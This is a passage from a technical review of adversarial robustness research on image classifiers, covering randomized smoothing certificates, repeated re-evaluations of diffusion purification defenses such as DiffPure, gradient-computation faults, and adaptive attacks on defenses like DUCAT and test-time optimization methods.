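Gao and colleagues prove the tradeoff for a very simple classifier. Each input is a single number, drawn from a normal distribution centered at −1 for one class and +1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The undefended classifier looks only at the sign. The attacker can move the input by up to 1, and the defense adds a random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Their calculations give the first two columns of figures, and multiplying them gives the third:

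| System | Correct without attack | Of those, still correct under attack | Correct under attack, out of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50.0% |
| Random defense, old classifier | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50.0% |
| Random defense, retrained classifier | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50.0% |
| Retrained, vote over many draws | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50.0% |

The middle column uses Gao and colleagues' definition of robust accuracy. By that measure, the random defense first adds 11 points, then loses some of them when the classifier is retrained and the rest under a majority vote. The last column uses the more common definition, under which the defense never improves robust accuracy. The apparent gain comes entirely from misclassifying more clean images, which are then excluded from the calculation. The exact match at 50% is specific to this budget, but any paper that reports robustness only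 for initially correct images can show a similar gain.

They also tested the idea on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using a ResNet-34 with 96.9% clean accuracy. The defense, a reduced version of BaRT, applied up to six random transformations and took a majority vote over 500 draws. The transformations initially lowered both clean accuracy and the attack's success rate. After the researchers retrained the network on transformed images, clean accuracy rose above 90% and the attack succeeded on nearly every image at a budget of 8/255.

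Gaussian noise gave a similar but weaker result. With a noise level of 0.3 or more, targeted attacks almost never worked on the original network but became much more effective after retraining.

The attacker in these experiments knows the range of possible transformations. Gao and colleagues accept that random preprocessing can still hinder an attacker who can make only a few queries. Tramèr and colleagues concluded from the defenses they broke that adding randomness rarely helps unless the defense has a principled reason for using it.

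### Where noise gives a proof

Randomized smoothing does have such a reason. It builds a new classifier from an existing one by adding Gaussian noise to the image many times and taking a majority vote. The noise has standard deviation σ in every color value. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that no change shorter than a certain ℓ2 length can alter the result of this vote. If the winning class has probability p under the noise and all the others together have 1 − p, that length is

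certified radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. For example, if σ = 0.5 and the classifier recognizes 90% of noisy copies, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.64.

The proof relies on the overlap between two clouds of noisy images, one around the original and one around the attacked image. If the attacker's change is short compared with σ, the clouds overlap so much that no classifier can treat them very differently. After a change of length d, the winning class still has a probability of at least

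Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

In the example, a change of length 0.25 leaves the leading class with at least 78%. The bound reaches 50% at a length of 0.64, and beyond that another class might win. The guarantee doesn't depend on a gradient or a particular attack, so it also covers future attacks.

In practice, p has to be estimated from a sample. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) uses 10,000 noisy copies per image and allows a 0.1% chance that the estimate is too high. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, this shows only that p is above about 99.93%, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius can't exceed about 1.6. A larger σ allows larger radii but hides more of the image and lowers clean accuracy.

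Invariance to the noise is essential here because the certified radius grows as the classifier labels more of the noisy copies correctly. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' experiments, because their attacks could make much larger changes. In a 224 by 224 image, changing every color value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 12, well beyond what smoothing can usually certify.

### Adding a denoiser

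Most pretrained classifiers do poorly on noisy images. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noise, but a later method called denoised smoothing instead puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The vote is then over

f(denoise(x + noise)),

and the same theorem applies, because it holds for any classifier, including one with a denoiser attached. The result is a plug-in defense with a certificate.

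Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, built this defense from existing models. For the ImageNet tests, they combined a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with a 305-million-parameter classifier and retrained neither. A diffusion model learns to remove noise at many levels, so they chose the level that matched σ. They used the model to estimate the clean image in one pass instead of removing the noise gradually over many passes. This was much faster and also made the classifier more accurate. They argue that the first pass already has all the information in the noisy image, and each later pass adds new noise that can only destroy some of it.

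The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet at several ℓ2 radii. Hedayatnia and colleagues ran the last three methods in their own tests.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, classifier trained on noise (2019) | 49.0% | 37.0% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.0% |
| Denoised smoothing, custom denoiser (2020) | 33.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% | not given | not given |
| Carlini and colleagues, diffusion denoiser | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
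| Diffusion denoiser, rerun | 62% | 54% | 40% | 30% | 13% |
| Rerun, classifier trained on denoised images | 68% | 59% | 49% | 39% | 22% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

Hedayatnia and colleagues note that the denoiser misjudges the noise. Some of the error remains in its output, so the classifier sees images unlike those it was trained on. They follow the gradient of the classifier's loss to find noise that makes this problem worse, then train the classifier on the resulting images.

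Hedayatnia and colleagues' 74% is not directly comparable with the earlier 71.1%, because they tested 100 images with a smaller classifier, while Carlini and colleagues tested 1,000. The rerun is a better baseline. Against the version trained on denoised images, the new method gains six points at a radius of 0.5 and one point at 2.0. With 100 images, one point is a single image, and the standard error of the 74% is more than four points.

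Certification is also slow. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image. One high-end GPU processed 825 copies per second, so each image took about two minutes. Kassis and colleagues consider this much computation prohibitive and point out that an attacker can make changes that are hard to see but exceed the certified radius.

### Certified ℓ2 radii and ℓ∞ budgets

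Certified accuracies from smoothing use the ℓ2 norm, but the best-known AutoAttack figures use ℓ∞. If an attacker changes each of an image's d color values by the same amount a, the ℓ2 length is a√d. A certified ℓ2 radius R therefore guarantees robustness only to ℓ∞ changes of up to

a = R / √d.

On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.5 covers only about 2.3/255, well below the usual 8/255. A 224 by 224 ImageNet image has 150,528 color values, so the same radius covers only 0.33/255, and a radius of 3.0 covers just under 2/255. Covering the usual 4/255 would require a radius of about 6.1, twice the largest in the table.

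The certified 74% on ImageNet is a lower bound on accuracy under very small changes. The 59.68% that the leading RobustBench model keeps under AutoAttack is an upper bound for changes 12 times as large in each color value, so it would be a mistake to rank the certified result above it.

A fairer comparison is possible on CIFAR-10, where RobustBench also has a leaderboard for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. At that budget, Carlini and colleagues certified 63.0% of images with an existing classifier and 65.5% after fine-tuning it. The leading adversarially trained network scores 84.97% under AutoAttack. All three figures use the same norm and budget, but the gap of almost 20 points reflects both a real difference between the models and the difference between proving robustness and failing to find an adversarial example.

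Purifiers such as DiffPure also add noise to an image and then remove it with a diffusion model. But they usually classify only one cleaned copy, so smoothing's certificates, which require a vote over many copies, usually don't apply to them.

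## One defense measured repeatedly: diffusion purification since 2022

DiffPure cleans an image with a diffusion model before an ordinary classifier labels it. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2022 was 70.64%, higher than that of the adversarially trained networks in the same comparison. Later tests of the same defense at the same perturbation budget, 8/255, gave results as low as 10.16%. Evaluators had changed how they computed the defense's gradient, how long they ran the attack and how many random trials they counted.

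### How DiffPure works

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, begin by adding Gaussian noise to the image, up to a chosen time t* in the diffusion model's noise schedule:

noisy image = √α · x + √(1 − α) · random noise,

where α falls from 1 toward 0 as t* rises from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10 they set t* to 0.1. With color values scaled from −1 to 1 and the usual schedule, this multiplies the image by about 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32. An attacker's change of 8/255 is only 0.06 on that scale. The diffusion model then removes the noise in 100 small steps, adding a little fresh noise along the way, and the classifier labels the result.

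The noise is meant to drown out the attacker's change so that the model can redraw a natural image. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together as the noise grows. But the proof doesn't show that any particular attacked image will get the right label, and too much noise erases the object in the picture. At t* = 0.1, clean accuracy is 89.02%, compared with about 95% for the classifier alone.

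### Computing the gradient

A white-box attack has to follow the gradient back through all 100 denoising steps, each of which runs a large neural network. If xₜ is the image at one stage and xₜ₋₁ the slightly cleaner image after it, the chain rule gives

gradient at xₜ = (derivative of xₜ₋₁ with respect to xₜ)ᵀ · gradient at xₜ₋₁.

Standard software stores every intermediate result of the forward pass for this calculation, so memory use grows with the number of steps. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit at most 20 steps into 40 GB. Researchers have used three ways around this:

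- **The adjoint method.** Nie and colleagues treat denoising as a differential equation and solve a second equation backward, from the clean image to the noisy one. It reconstructs the intermediate images and the gradient together, so the software doesn't have to store them. The result is exact in theory, but numerical errors can spoil it.
- **A surrogate process.** Lee and Kim remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps when computing the gradient. They then test the adversarial images on the real 100-step defense.
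- **Checkpointing.** The software saves only the image after each step. On the way back, it reruns one step at a time from the saved image, computes that step's derivative and discards the rest. This gives the exact gradient for the cost of roughly one more forward pass. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, proposed it for attacks on purifiers.

Lee and Kim compared the first two using PGD with 200 steps and 20 random draws per gradient (EOT):

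| Gradient method | Denoising steps used for the gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint | 100 | 74.38% |
| Surrogate | 4 | 62.93% |
| Surrogate | 10 | 50.12% |
| Surrogate | 20 | 46.84% |

Even gradients from a rough four-step approximation of the defense produced a stronger attack than the adjoint method. Lee and Kim also tested a version of DiffPure with only ten denoising steps and no fresh noise, whose exact gradient fits in memory. Its accuracy under attack was 70.47% with adjoint gradients and 35.96% with ordinary backpropagation, which is strong evidence that the adjoint gradients were poor.

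The same problem affected SODEF, a defense that adds a neural ODE block to a classifier. Under AutoAttack, the classifier scored 53.69% without the block. With the block, it scored 57.76% when the attack used adjoint gradients but 49.28% when it used ordinary ones, so the block lowered accuracy by about four points instead of raising it by that much. The accuracy of DISCO, the preprocessing defense with the large reported lead over RobustBench models, fell from 47.18% under BPDA to 0% when Lee and Kim used its real gradient.

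### The figures side by side

All rows below are for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet classifiers and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. "200 × 20" means 200 attack steps with 20 draws per gradient.

| Test | Classifier | Gradient | Attack | Trials | Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | 28-10 | Adjoint | AutoAttack, 20 draws | One | 512 | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | 28-10 | Adjoint | PGD, 200 × 20 | One | 512 | 74.38% |
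| Lee and Kim, 2023 | 28-10 | Surrogate | AutoAttack, 100 × 20 | One | 512 | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | 28-10 | Surrogate | PGD, 200 × 20 | One | 512 | 46.84% |
| Kang and colleagues, 2023 | 28-10 | Checkpointing (disputed) | DiffAttack | One | 64? | 46.88% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2024 | 28-10 | Checkpointing | PGD, 20 × 10 | One | 1,024 | 55.96% |
| Liu and colleagues, 2024 | 28-10 | Checkpointing | PGD, 200 × 20 | One | 1,024 | 48.93% |
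| DiffHammer, 2024 | 70-16 | Faulty surrogate | DiffHammer, 10 draws | Worst of ten | 512? | 22.66% |
| Kassis and colleagues, 2025 | 28-10 | Checkpointing | AutoAttack, 10 × 128 | One | 256 | 48.05% |
| Kassis and colleagues, 2025 | 70-16 | Checkpointing | AutoAttack, 100 × 10 | One | 256 | 35.16% |
| Kassis and colleagues, 2025 | 70-16 | Checkpointing | AutoAttack, 100 × 10 | Worst of ten | 256 | 17.19% |
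| Kassis and colleagues, 2025 | 70-16 | Checkpointing | AutoAttack, 100 × 10 | Majority of ten | 256 | 39.45% |

Sample sizes with question marks are inferred from the published percentages. For example, all nine accuracies that Kang and colleagues report for DiffPure under their own attack, DiffAttack, are multiples of 1/64. If they used 64 images, the standard error of the 46.88% is about six percentage points. Kassis and colleagues also say that DiffAttack's tests on DiffPure still used the adjoint method, although the DiffAttack paper presents checkpointing as part of the attack.

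### Better gradients or stricter scoring

The 48.05% and the 17.19% come from the same paper, but they were measured on different classifiers with attacks of different lengths, so the difference between them isn't the effect of stricter scoring.

The effect of the gradient is clearest in Lee and Kim's results, where replacing the adjoint method with the surrogate lowered accuracy by 27.5 points with the same attack, classifier, number of images and scoring. An evaluator who used only AutoAttack would have seen much less of this, because accuracy under AutoAttack with the surrogate gradient was still 63.60%, only seven points below the original figure. Lee and Kim used the rand version of AutoAttack, which can stop once it finds an image that the system misclassifies only occasionally.

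The majority-vote results also isolate the effect of the gradient. Kassis and colleagues measured 72.27% robust accuracy on the larger classifier with BPDA and 39.45% with exact gradients. Both figures use ten votes, so stricter scoring can't explain the difference of almost 33 points.

The last three rows of the table show the effect of scoring. Accuracy falls by 18 points, from 35.16% to 17.19%, when scoring uses the worst of ten trials instead of one. But Kassis and colleagues describe the worst-case test as ten trials at every step of the attack, which stops at the first success, so an image could face up to 1,000 trials over 100 steps. An image with a constant 0.5% chance of error per trial would fail at least once in 1,000 trials about 99% of the time. The 35.16% figure seems to come from the same procedure with one trial per step.

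In the login example, an attacker whose image fools a private copy through a lucky noise draw still has to fool the real system, which draws new noise on each of the ten attempts. The 17.19% may therefore understate that system's robustness, unless the attacker keeps improving the image after the first failure. Testing the final images again with ten new draws would show whether it does.

Accuracy falls less when evaluators test only the final image, and only once. On the smaller classifier, it fell from 70.64% to between 46% and 49% in the strongest tests. On the larger one, it fell from 71.29% to 51.13% with Lee and Kim's surrogate. Better gradients and longer attacks explain these drops. The further drop to 17.19% comes from both stronger attacks and more chances for the defense to fail.

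Kassis and colleagues also claim a large improvement over Liu and colleagues, who had already used checkpointing. They compare their robust accuracy of 48.05% with 62.11%, a figure from the faulty rand version of AutoAttack. Liu and colleagues' longest PGD attack left 48.93%, less than one point above Kassis and colleagues' result. In a second comparison, Kassis and colleagues report 30.86% and Liu and colleagues 56.25%. Kassis and colleagues counted an image as broken if the defense failed in any of 20 trials, whereas Liu and colleagues describe using 20 evaluations to choose the most effective adversarial image. If Liu and colleagues then scored the chosen image in a single trial, the difference in scoring could explain much of the 25-point gap.

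### Faults in the gradient code

Checkpointing gives an exact gradient only if the rerun steps match the original ones. Kassis and colleagues inspected earlier attacks and list five ways in which the gradient can go wrong:

| Fault | What happens | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Too few draws | The averaged gradient is noisy | The noise kept falling until about 64 draws; most earlier tests used 10 to 20 |
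| Mismatched times | Rounding makes the rerun step use a slightly different time from the original | Over 100 steps, an error as large as the gradient itself |
| Randomness not reproduced | The rerun draws new noise, or the graphics processor chooses a different routine | The routine alone causes an error below 0.01% in DiffPure; new noise can matter more in guided purifiers |
| Missing guidance gradients | The software ignores paths through which the original image steers the denoising | In GDMP, an error many times larger than the gradient |
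| Mixed step sizes | DiffHammer's code runs small steps forward but computes derivatives for larger ones | An error about as large as the gradient |

They measured these errors on single CIFAR-10 images, so the last column gives only a rough idea of their size. Their reruns of earlier attacks are better evidence that the faults mattered. With corrected gradients, DiffPure's worst-of-ten accuracy fell from 22.66% to 10.16% under DiffHammer's attack and from 33.79% to 15.63% under DiffAttack.

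### Guided purifiers

Missing guidance gradients matter most for purifiers that keep using the input image during purification. GDMP purifies a CIFAR-10 image four times and, at each denoising step, pulls the result toward the input to preserve more of its content. Its accuracy was about 90% when the attacker ignored the purifier, 75.59% under BPDA and 24.06% with Lee and Kim's surrogate. Kassis and colleagues measured 19.53% in one trial on the smaller classifier and 7.03% in the worst of ten trials on the larger one.

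The guidance itself may reduce robustness. Under BPDA, Lee and Kim measured 74% to 76% robust accuracy both with and without it. With surrogate gradients, robust accuracy was 38.44% without guidance, 24.06% with guidance that minimized the squared difference from the input, and 6.88% with guidance that used a measure of structural similarity. This is probably because keeping the purified image close to the input also preserves the attacker's change.

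MimicDiffusion generates the whole image from noise, using the input only as guidance. Its reported robust accuracy was 92.67% on the smaller classifier. Because the guidance is itself a gradient, an attack needs second derivatives. Standard software doesn't compute these by default, so according to Kassis and colleagues, the original test had no meaningful gradient to follow.

With the missing paths restored, accuracy fell to 2.73% in the worst of 128 trials. This score is very strict because it counts even rare failures, but a majority vote over 128 copies still gave only 25.78%. Rare failures therefore can't explain most of the drop.

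### ImageNet

The ImageNet figures for DiffPure have fallen in a similar way. These are at the customary budget of 4/255:

| Classifier | Nie and colleagues, one trial | Kang and colleagues, one trial | Kassis and colleagues, worst of eight | Kassis and colleagues, majority of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 40.93% | 28.13% | not given | not given |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 44.39% | 31.25% | 12.11% | 29.69% |
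| DeiT-S | 43.18% | 32.81% | 21.09% | 32.81% |

Longer attacks lower measured accuracy here too, but few research groups have the compute to run them. Liu and colleagues tested a DiffPure-style purifier with a ResNet-101 and measured 46.92% robust accuracy with 20 PGD steps and ten draws. With 200 steps and 20 draws, accuracy fell to 35.31%. The longer test took about seven days on eight graphics cards for 1,024 images.

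### Why earlier attacks had failed

Evaluators agree that the early figures were too high but disagree about why. DiffHammer proposes that an image's random purification paths fall into two groups, those an attack can exploit and those it can't. Averaging the gradient over both would mix useful directions with misleading ones, so its attack concentrates on the vulnerable paths. DiffAttack, by Kang and colleagues, instead attributes the high figures to gradients that vanish over the long purification computation. It adds a second loss that pushes the partly denoised images away from the noisy images at the matching steps of the noising process, which gives the attack a signal at intermediate steps.

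Kassis and colleagues reject both explanations. They argue that a correct average gradient already shifts the whole range of purified images toward a wrong class, so the vulnerable group isn't fixed and the attack needs no special additions. They prove that the gradient averaged over many draws approaches the gradient of the overall chance of error. But the proof doesn't show how far an attack can raise that chance within the budget, or that PGD will find the best way to raise it.

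Their own experiments give each side some support. All the attacks below used corrected gradients and the larger CIFAR-10 classifier:

| Attack | DiffPure, worst of ten | DiffPure, majority | GDMP, worst of ten | GDMP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack without additions | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| DiffAttack | 15.63% | 39.45% | 3.91% | 14.45% |
| DiffHammer | 10.16% | 38.28% | 7.81% | 25.39% |

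Under worst-case scoring on DiffPure, DiffHammer broke 18 more of the 256 images than AutoAttack did. Kassis and colleagues attribute the differences in worst-case accuracy to random variation, but if both attacks ran on the same images, this gap is at least two standard errors and unlikely to be chance. DiffHammer's method may suit worst-case scoring, where one vulnerable path is enough to break an image. A majority vote requires errors on most paths, and under that scoring DiffHammer was within three images of AutoAttack on DiffPure and clearly worse on GDMP.

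Liu and colleagues offer another explanation, that DiffPure's accuracy comes mainly from the attacker not knowing the random draws. They tested a version of DiffPure with a smaller diffusion model, and its accuracy fell from 47.27% to 16.80% when the attacker knew all the noise. Accuracy fell to 45.41% when the attacker knew only the noise added at the start, and to 35.25% when the attacker knew only the noise added during denoising. If purification itself removed the attacker's changes, knowing the noise should matter much less. This explanation is compatible with Kassis and colleagues' results, since a correct average gradient can be the best guide for an attacker who doesn't know the draws and still be less useful than knowing them.

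### An attack with a different limit

Kassis and colleagues also built a low-frequency attack. It makes smooth changes across neighboring pixels, because random noise hides smooth changes less easily than sharp ones. Against DiffPure with a majority vote over 128 copies, the attack reduced accuracy to 2.73% and 3.13% on the two CIFAR-10 classifiers. On ImageNet, with a vote over eight copies, it reduced accuracy to 0% on all three classifiers.

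These figures don't belong in the tables above because the attack has no ℓ∞ budget. It limits the change with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look to a person, so individual color values can change by more than 8/255. The results show that voting doesn't protect DiffPure against such changes, but they don't measure its accuracy at 8/255. An adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure did no better, at 0.78%.

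### What purification still offers

Majority voting preserves part of DiffPure's robustness under the ℓ∞ budget. With 128 votes, Kassis and colleagues measured 47.72% robust accuracy and 92.19% clean accuracy on the larger CIFAR-10 classifier, even though the attack also averaged 128 draws per gradient. An ordinary classifier without the purifier would score about 0%. Purifying one image 128 times took about 26.5 seconds on an A100 GPU. The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has 73.71% robust accuracy without a purifier.

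Better training of the diffusion model may also help. Liu and colleagues trained it on attacked images, and accuracy under their 200-step attack rose from 48.93% to 55.76%. Related models also improved when the attacker knew all the random draws, so the gain doesn't seem to come only from randomness. Lee and Kim instead purified each image eight times, with little noise at first and more later, and combined ten such runs. Their lowest accuracy across six surrogates was 55.82%. The evaluation of ADBM, a variant that learns to turn noisy attacked images back into clean ones, also used fuller gradients than the original DiffPure test. All these results are more credible than those from the adjoint method, but they remain upper bounds on robust accuracy.

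The case for adding a purifier to a robust classifier is weaker. Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure improved adversarially trained networks, but Lee and Kim got the opposite result for two such networks when they attacked the combination with direct gradients, using a purifier with five denoising steps. One network's robust accuracy fell from 69.03% without the purifier to 58.24% with it at the usual noise level and 52.97% at twice the diffusion time. The second network's fell from 55.32% to 54.02% and 51.52%, respectively.

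Newer purification papers don't always use the stronger tests. *MANI-Pure* (2025), for example, uses ten attack steps with ten draws per gradient, and runs the standard version of AutoAttack, which is meant for deterministic models. Going from 20 steps and ten draws to 200 steps and 20 draws lowered DiffPure's measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by seven points, so ten steps are probably too few to give a tight bound for a similar purifier. Kassis and colleagues argue that their findings extend to most later variants because these build on the same basic method, but they report measurements only for DiffPure, GDMP and MimicDiffusion.

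## Designing an attack for one defense and checking the attack itself

DiffPure's measured accuracy fell largely because evaluators computed its gradient more accurately. Other defenses have usable gradients, but standard attacks still fail against them because those attacks optimize the wrong objective. Finding such failures requires an adaptive attack, which Athalye and colleagues define as one built after the defense is completely specified, using everything known about it and limited only by the threat model. If the designers change the defense, the attacker can adapt again, as Carlini did with each new version of Sabre.

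### How to build an adaptive attack

Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defenses from leading conferences and described how they found each attack, including the ideas that failed. Nearly all of the original papers already included some kind of adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented every defense, and in most cases reduced accuracy to that of a baseline model. They contacted all the designers, and everyone who replied agreed that the attacks worked.

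None of this required new techniques. The original evaluations had often reused an attack that broke some earlier defense, without changing it to suit the new one. Tramèr and colleagues instead began by reading each paper for reasons the defense might fail, and then read its code. They wrote a loss for the attack to maximize, chose a method for maximizing it, and revised both after each failed attempt. Six principles came up repeatedly:

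| Principle | Defenses it applied to, of 13 |
|---|---|
| Attack the complete defense, or something close to it | 7 |
| Find the few parts that matter and target those | 6 |
| Change the objective if another one is easier to optimize | 6 |
| Make sure a higher loss always means a stronger attack | 5 |
| Try several methods of optimizing the same loss | 5 |
| When adding adversarial training, train against a strong adaptive attack | 3 |

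The most important advice is to keep the attack simple. Tramèr and colleagues started with something close to ordinary PGD and added complications only when it failed, because it is easier to diagnose why a simple attack failed. Every one of their successful attacks was simpler than the adaptive attacks in the defense's original paper.

The fourth principle is easy to violate without noticing. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives the correct class a probability of 40% and the others 30% each. The prediction is correct, and the cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.40, or 0.92. If the correct class instead gets 45% and the others get 50% and 5%, the prediction is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. An attack that perfectly maximized this loss would choose the first image, which is classified correctly, over the second. The mismatch is usually small for ordinary classifiers, but an added component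 can make it much larger.

Changing the objective is especially useful against detectors, which reject suspicious images. The attacker picks an ordinary photograph from another class and alters the original image until the classifier's internal features for it match those for the photograph. If the match is close, both the classifier and the detector treat the altered image like an ordinary one.

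Many papers combine a new component with adversarial training and report that the combination works better than either alone. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the component weakens the attack used during training, the network never learns to resist strong attacks.

### Dummy classes and the wrong objective

*New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced DUCAT, a plug-in defense that shows how much a standard attack's objective can differ from causing a real error. DUCAT doubles a classifier's outputs from K to 2K by pairing each real class with a "dummy" class. On CIFAR-10, output 7 might be "frog" and output 17 "dummy frog".

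For the last 25 of 130 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set, the network learns to give clean frogs 75% "frog" and 25% "dummy frog", and to put attacked frogs entirely in "dummy frog". Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary adversarial training costs clean accuracy because it forces clean and attacked images into the same class. When the network is in use, a final step converts every dummy class back to its partner:

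prediction = k, if the highest of the 2K logits is either z_k or z_(k+K).

For an image of class y, a real error therefore requires

max(z_y, z_(y+K)) < the highest logit of any other class, real or dummy.

A standard attack has an easier target. It only tries to get

z_y < the highest of all the other logits, including z_(y+K).

An attack can reach this target by moving the image from "frog" to "dummy frog", which is exactly where training has taught the network to put attacked frogs. In this invented example, only the last row is a real error:

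| Image | Frog | Dummy frog | Highest other logit | Standard attack's target reached | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 3 | 2 | no | frog |
| After a standard attack | 3 | 5 | 2.5 | yes | frog |
| After an attack on both logits | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | yes | another class |

If AutoAttack receives all 2K outputs, it counts the second image as broken and doesn't run its remaining attacks on that image. The final step then turns "dummy frog" back into "frog", so the image counts as correctly classified.

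DAWA, the attack by Yu and colleagues, lowers both logits together. Its loss is a weighted sum of two cross-entropy terms, both of which rescale the logits as in the MIFPE loss:

DAWA loss = α · (loss for class y) + (1 − α) · (loss for class y + K),

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−c(z_y − z_(y+K)))).

The weight α shifts the attack toward lowering whichever logit is higher. In the example, with c = 2, α is 0.998 for the original image, so the attack begins by lowering "frog". When "dummy frog" leads by 2, α falls to 0.018 and nearly all the weight is on lowering "dummy frog" instead. Yu and colleagues found that a c of about 2 worked best on one of their models. A very large c, which switches abruptly between the two terms, weakened the attack.

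The tests cover DUCAT with three adversarial training recipes. All tests use a budget of 8/255. The first two columns of figures are results Wang and colleagues reported for a ResNet-18. The longer version of DAWA also targets specific wrong classes.

| Dataset and recipe | Without DUCAT, AutoAttack | With DUCAT, AutoAttack | With DUCAT, DAWA, 100 steps | With DUCAT, DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
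| CIFAR-10, standard | 46.74% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 46.70% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| CIFAR-10, consistency | 47.72% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 25.02% | 25.20% | 16.56% | 10.55% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 25.00% | 27.44% | 20.92% | 17.33% |
| CIFAR-100, consistency | 25.39% | 25.66% | 19.16% | 14.21% |

DUCAT raises accuracy under AutoAttack in every row, but DAWA brings that accuracy well below that of the network without DUCAT. Stronger attacks have rarely lowered AutoAttack figures much for plain adversarially trained networks, so DUCAT almost certainly reduces robustness in these tests. It also raises clean accuracy, from 82.92% to 88.81% in the first row, which is the usual tradeoff between accuracy and robustness.

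The exact size of the fall in the first row is less certain. The published 58.61% is an average over three trained networks. Yu and colleagues' table repeats that figure and the clean and PGD accuracies to the second decimal, so they may have compared a published average with new attacks on a single network. A chart in the same paper gives 56.80% under AutoAttack, 35.60% under the short version of DAWA and 26.42% under the long one, and the paper does not explain the differences. Both sets of figures show a fall of about 30 points.

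Results under other attacks also hint at the problem. A margin loss usually finds more errors than cross-entropy, but on the standard CIFAR-10 model it left 73.03% accuracy, compared with 62.71% under PGD. The margin loss may push images deeper into the dummy class, which would explain the higher accuracy.

Wang and colleagues had considered an attacker who avoids the paired dummy class by aiming at a randomly chosen class. Accuracy was higher than under their untargeted attack, so they concluded that such attacks were less dangerous. However, a single random target makes for a weak attack on any network, so it is more useful to compare networks with and without DUCAT under the same attack. With random real classes as targets, adding DUCAT lowered accuracy from 73.02% to 70.23% for the standard CIFAR-10 network and from 74.26% to 72.41% for the consistency recipe. These two recipes had gained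 the most under AutoAttack.

They also argued that white-box knowledge covers the architecture, weights, gradients and training data, but not the final step that maps dummy classes back to real ones. Designers could shuffle the pairs, so attackers would have to work them out by querying the system. This would make the 58.61% a result against an attacker who doesn't know part of the defense. An attacker with the weights could probably find the pairs anyway by running a few clean images through the network, because training puts 25% of each clean image's probability on its paired dummy class.

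### Defenses that optimize during testing

A standard attack can fail against test-time optimization defenses even when its objective is right, because the optimization adjusts to each change the attacker makes. Croce and colleagues studied nine defenses and had to use different methods for different ones. The table compares their CIFAR-10 results with the original claims. The budget is 8/255, except for the activation corrections, which they tested at 2/255.

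| What the defense does | Time per image, relative to base model | Reported | Re-evaluated | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a neural ODE layer | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Corrects the activations | 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Adjusts the image from a noisy start (hedge defense) | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Adds an "anti-adversary" to the image | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
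| Purifies with a self-supervised objective | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Purifies in one learned step | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Purifies with a learned objective | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Purifies with help from additional images | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Purifies with an energy-based generative model | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

The defenses measurably improved robustness only when added to networks that had little or none. The energy-based purifier produced the largest gain, from 0% to 33.7%, but it takes 176 times as long to classify an image. Ordinary adversarial training does better without that slowdown.

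The neural ODE defense shows how a transfer test can go wrong. Its transfer test ran AutoAttack on the base model and passed the resulting images to the defended model. When AutoAttack finds no error, it returns the original image. The base model withstood the attack on more than half of the images, so most of those passed to the defended model were unaltered. AutoAttack also stops as soon as it fools the base model, even if a slightly different model would still classify the image correctly.

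Croce and colleagues instead used APGD to maximize the loss on every image. On 1,000 images, the defended model's accuracy was 60.9% with the AutoAttack images and 52.2% with the new ones. Both sets of adversarial images were made on the same base model with the same budget.

Robust accuracy for some of these defenses is also hard to interpret unless the paper states what the attacker knows and can alter. If a defense processes images in batches, the attacker might alter one image or the whole batch. If it uses extra images for comparison, the attacker may or may not know which ones.

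More recent defenses apply the same idea to CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions and can therefore sort pictures into classes it was never specifically trained on. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) proposes Test-time Counterattacks, which needs no training. CLIP turns an image x into a list of numbers f(x), called an embedding. Before classifying the image, the defense uses PGD to find a second change that moves the embedding as far as possible from its starting point:

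counterattack = the change d with ‖d‖ ≤ 4/255 that maximizes ‖f(x + d) − f(x)‖.

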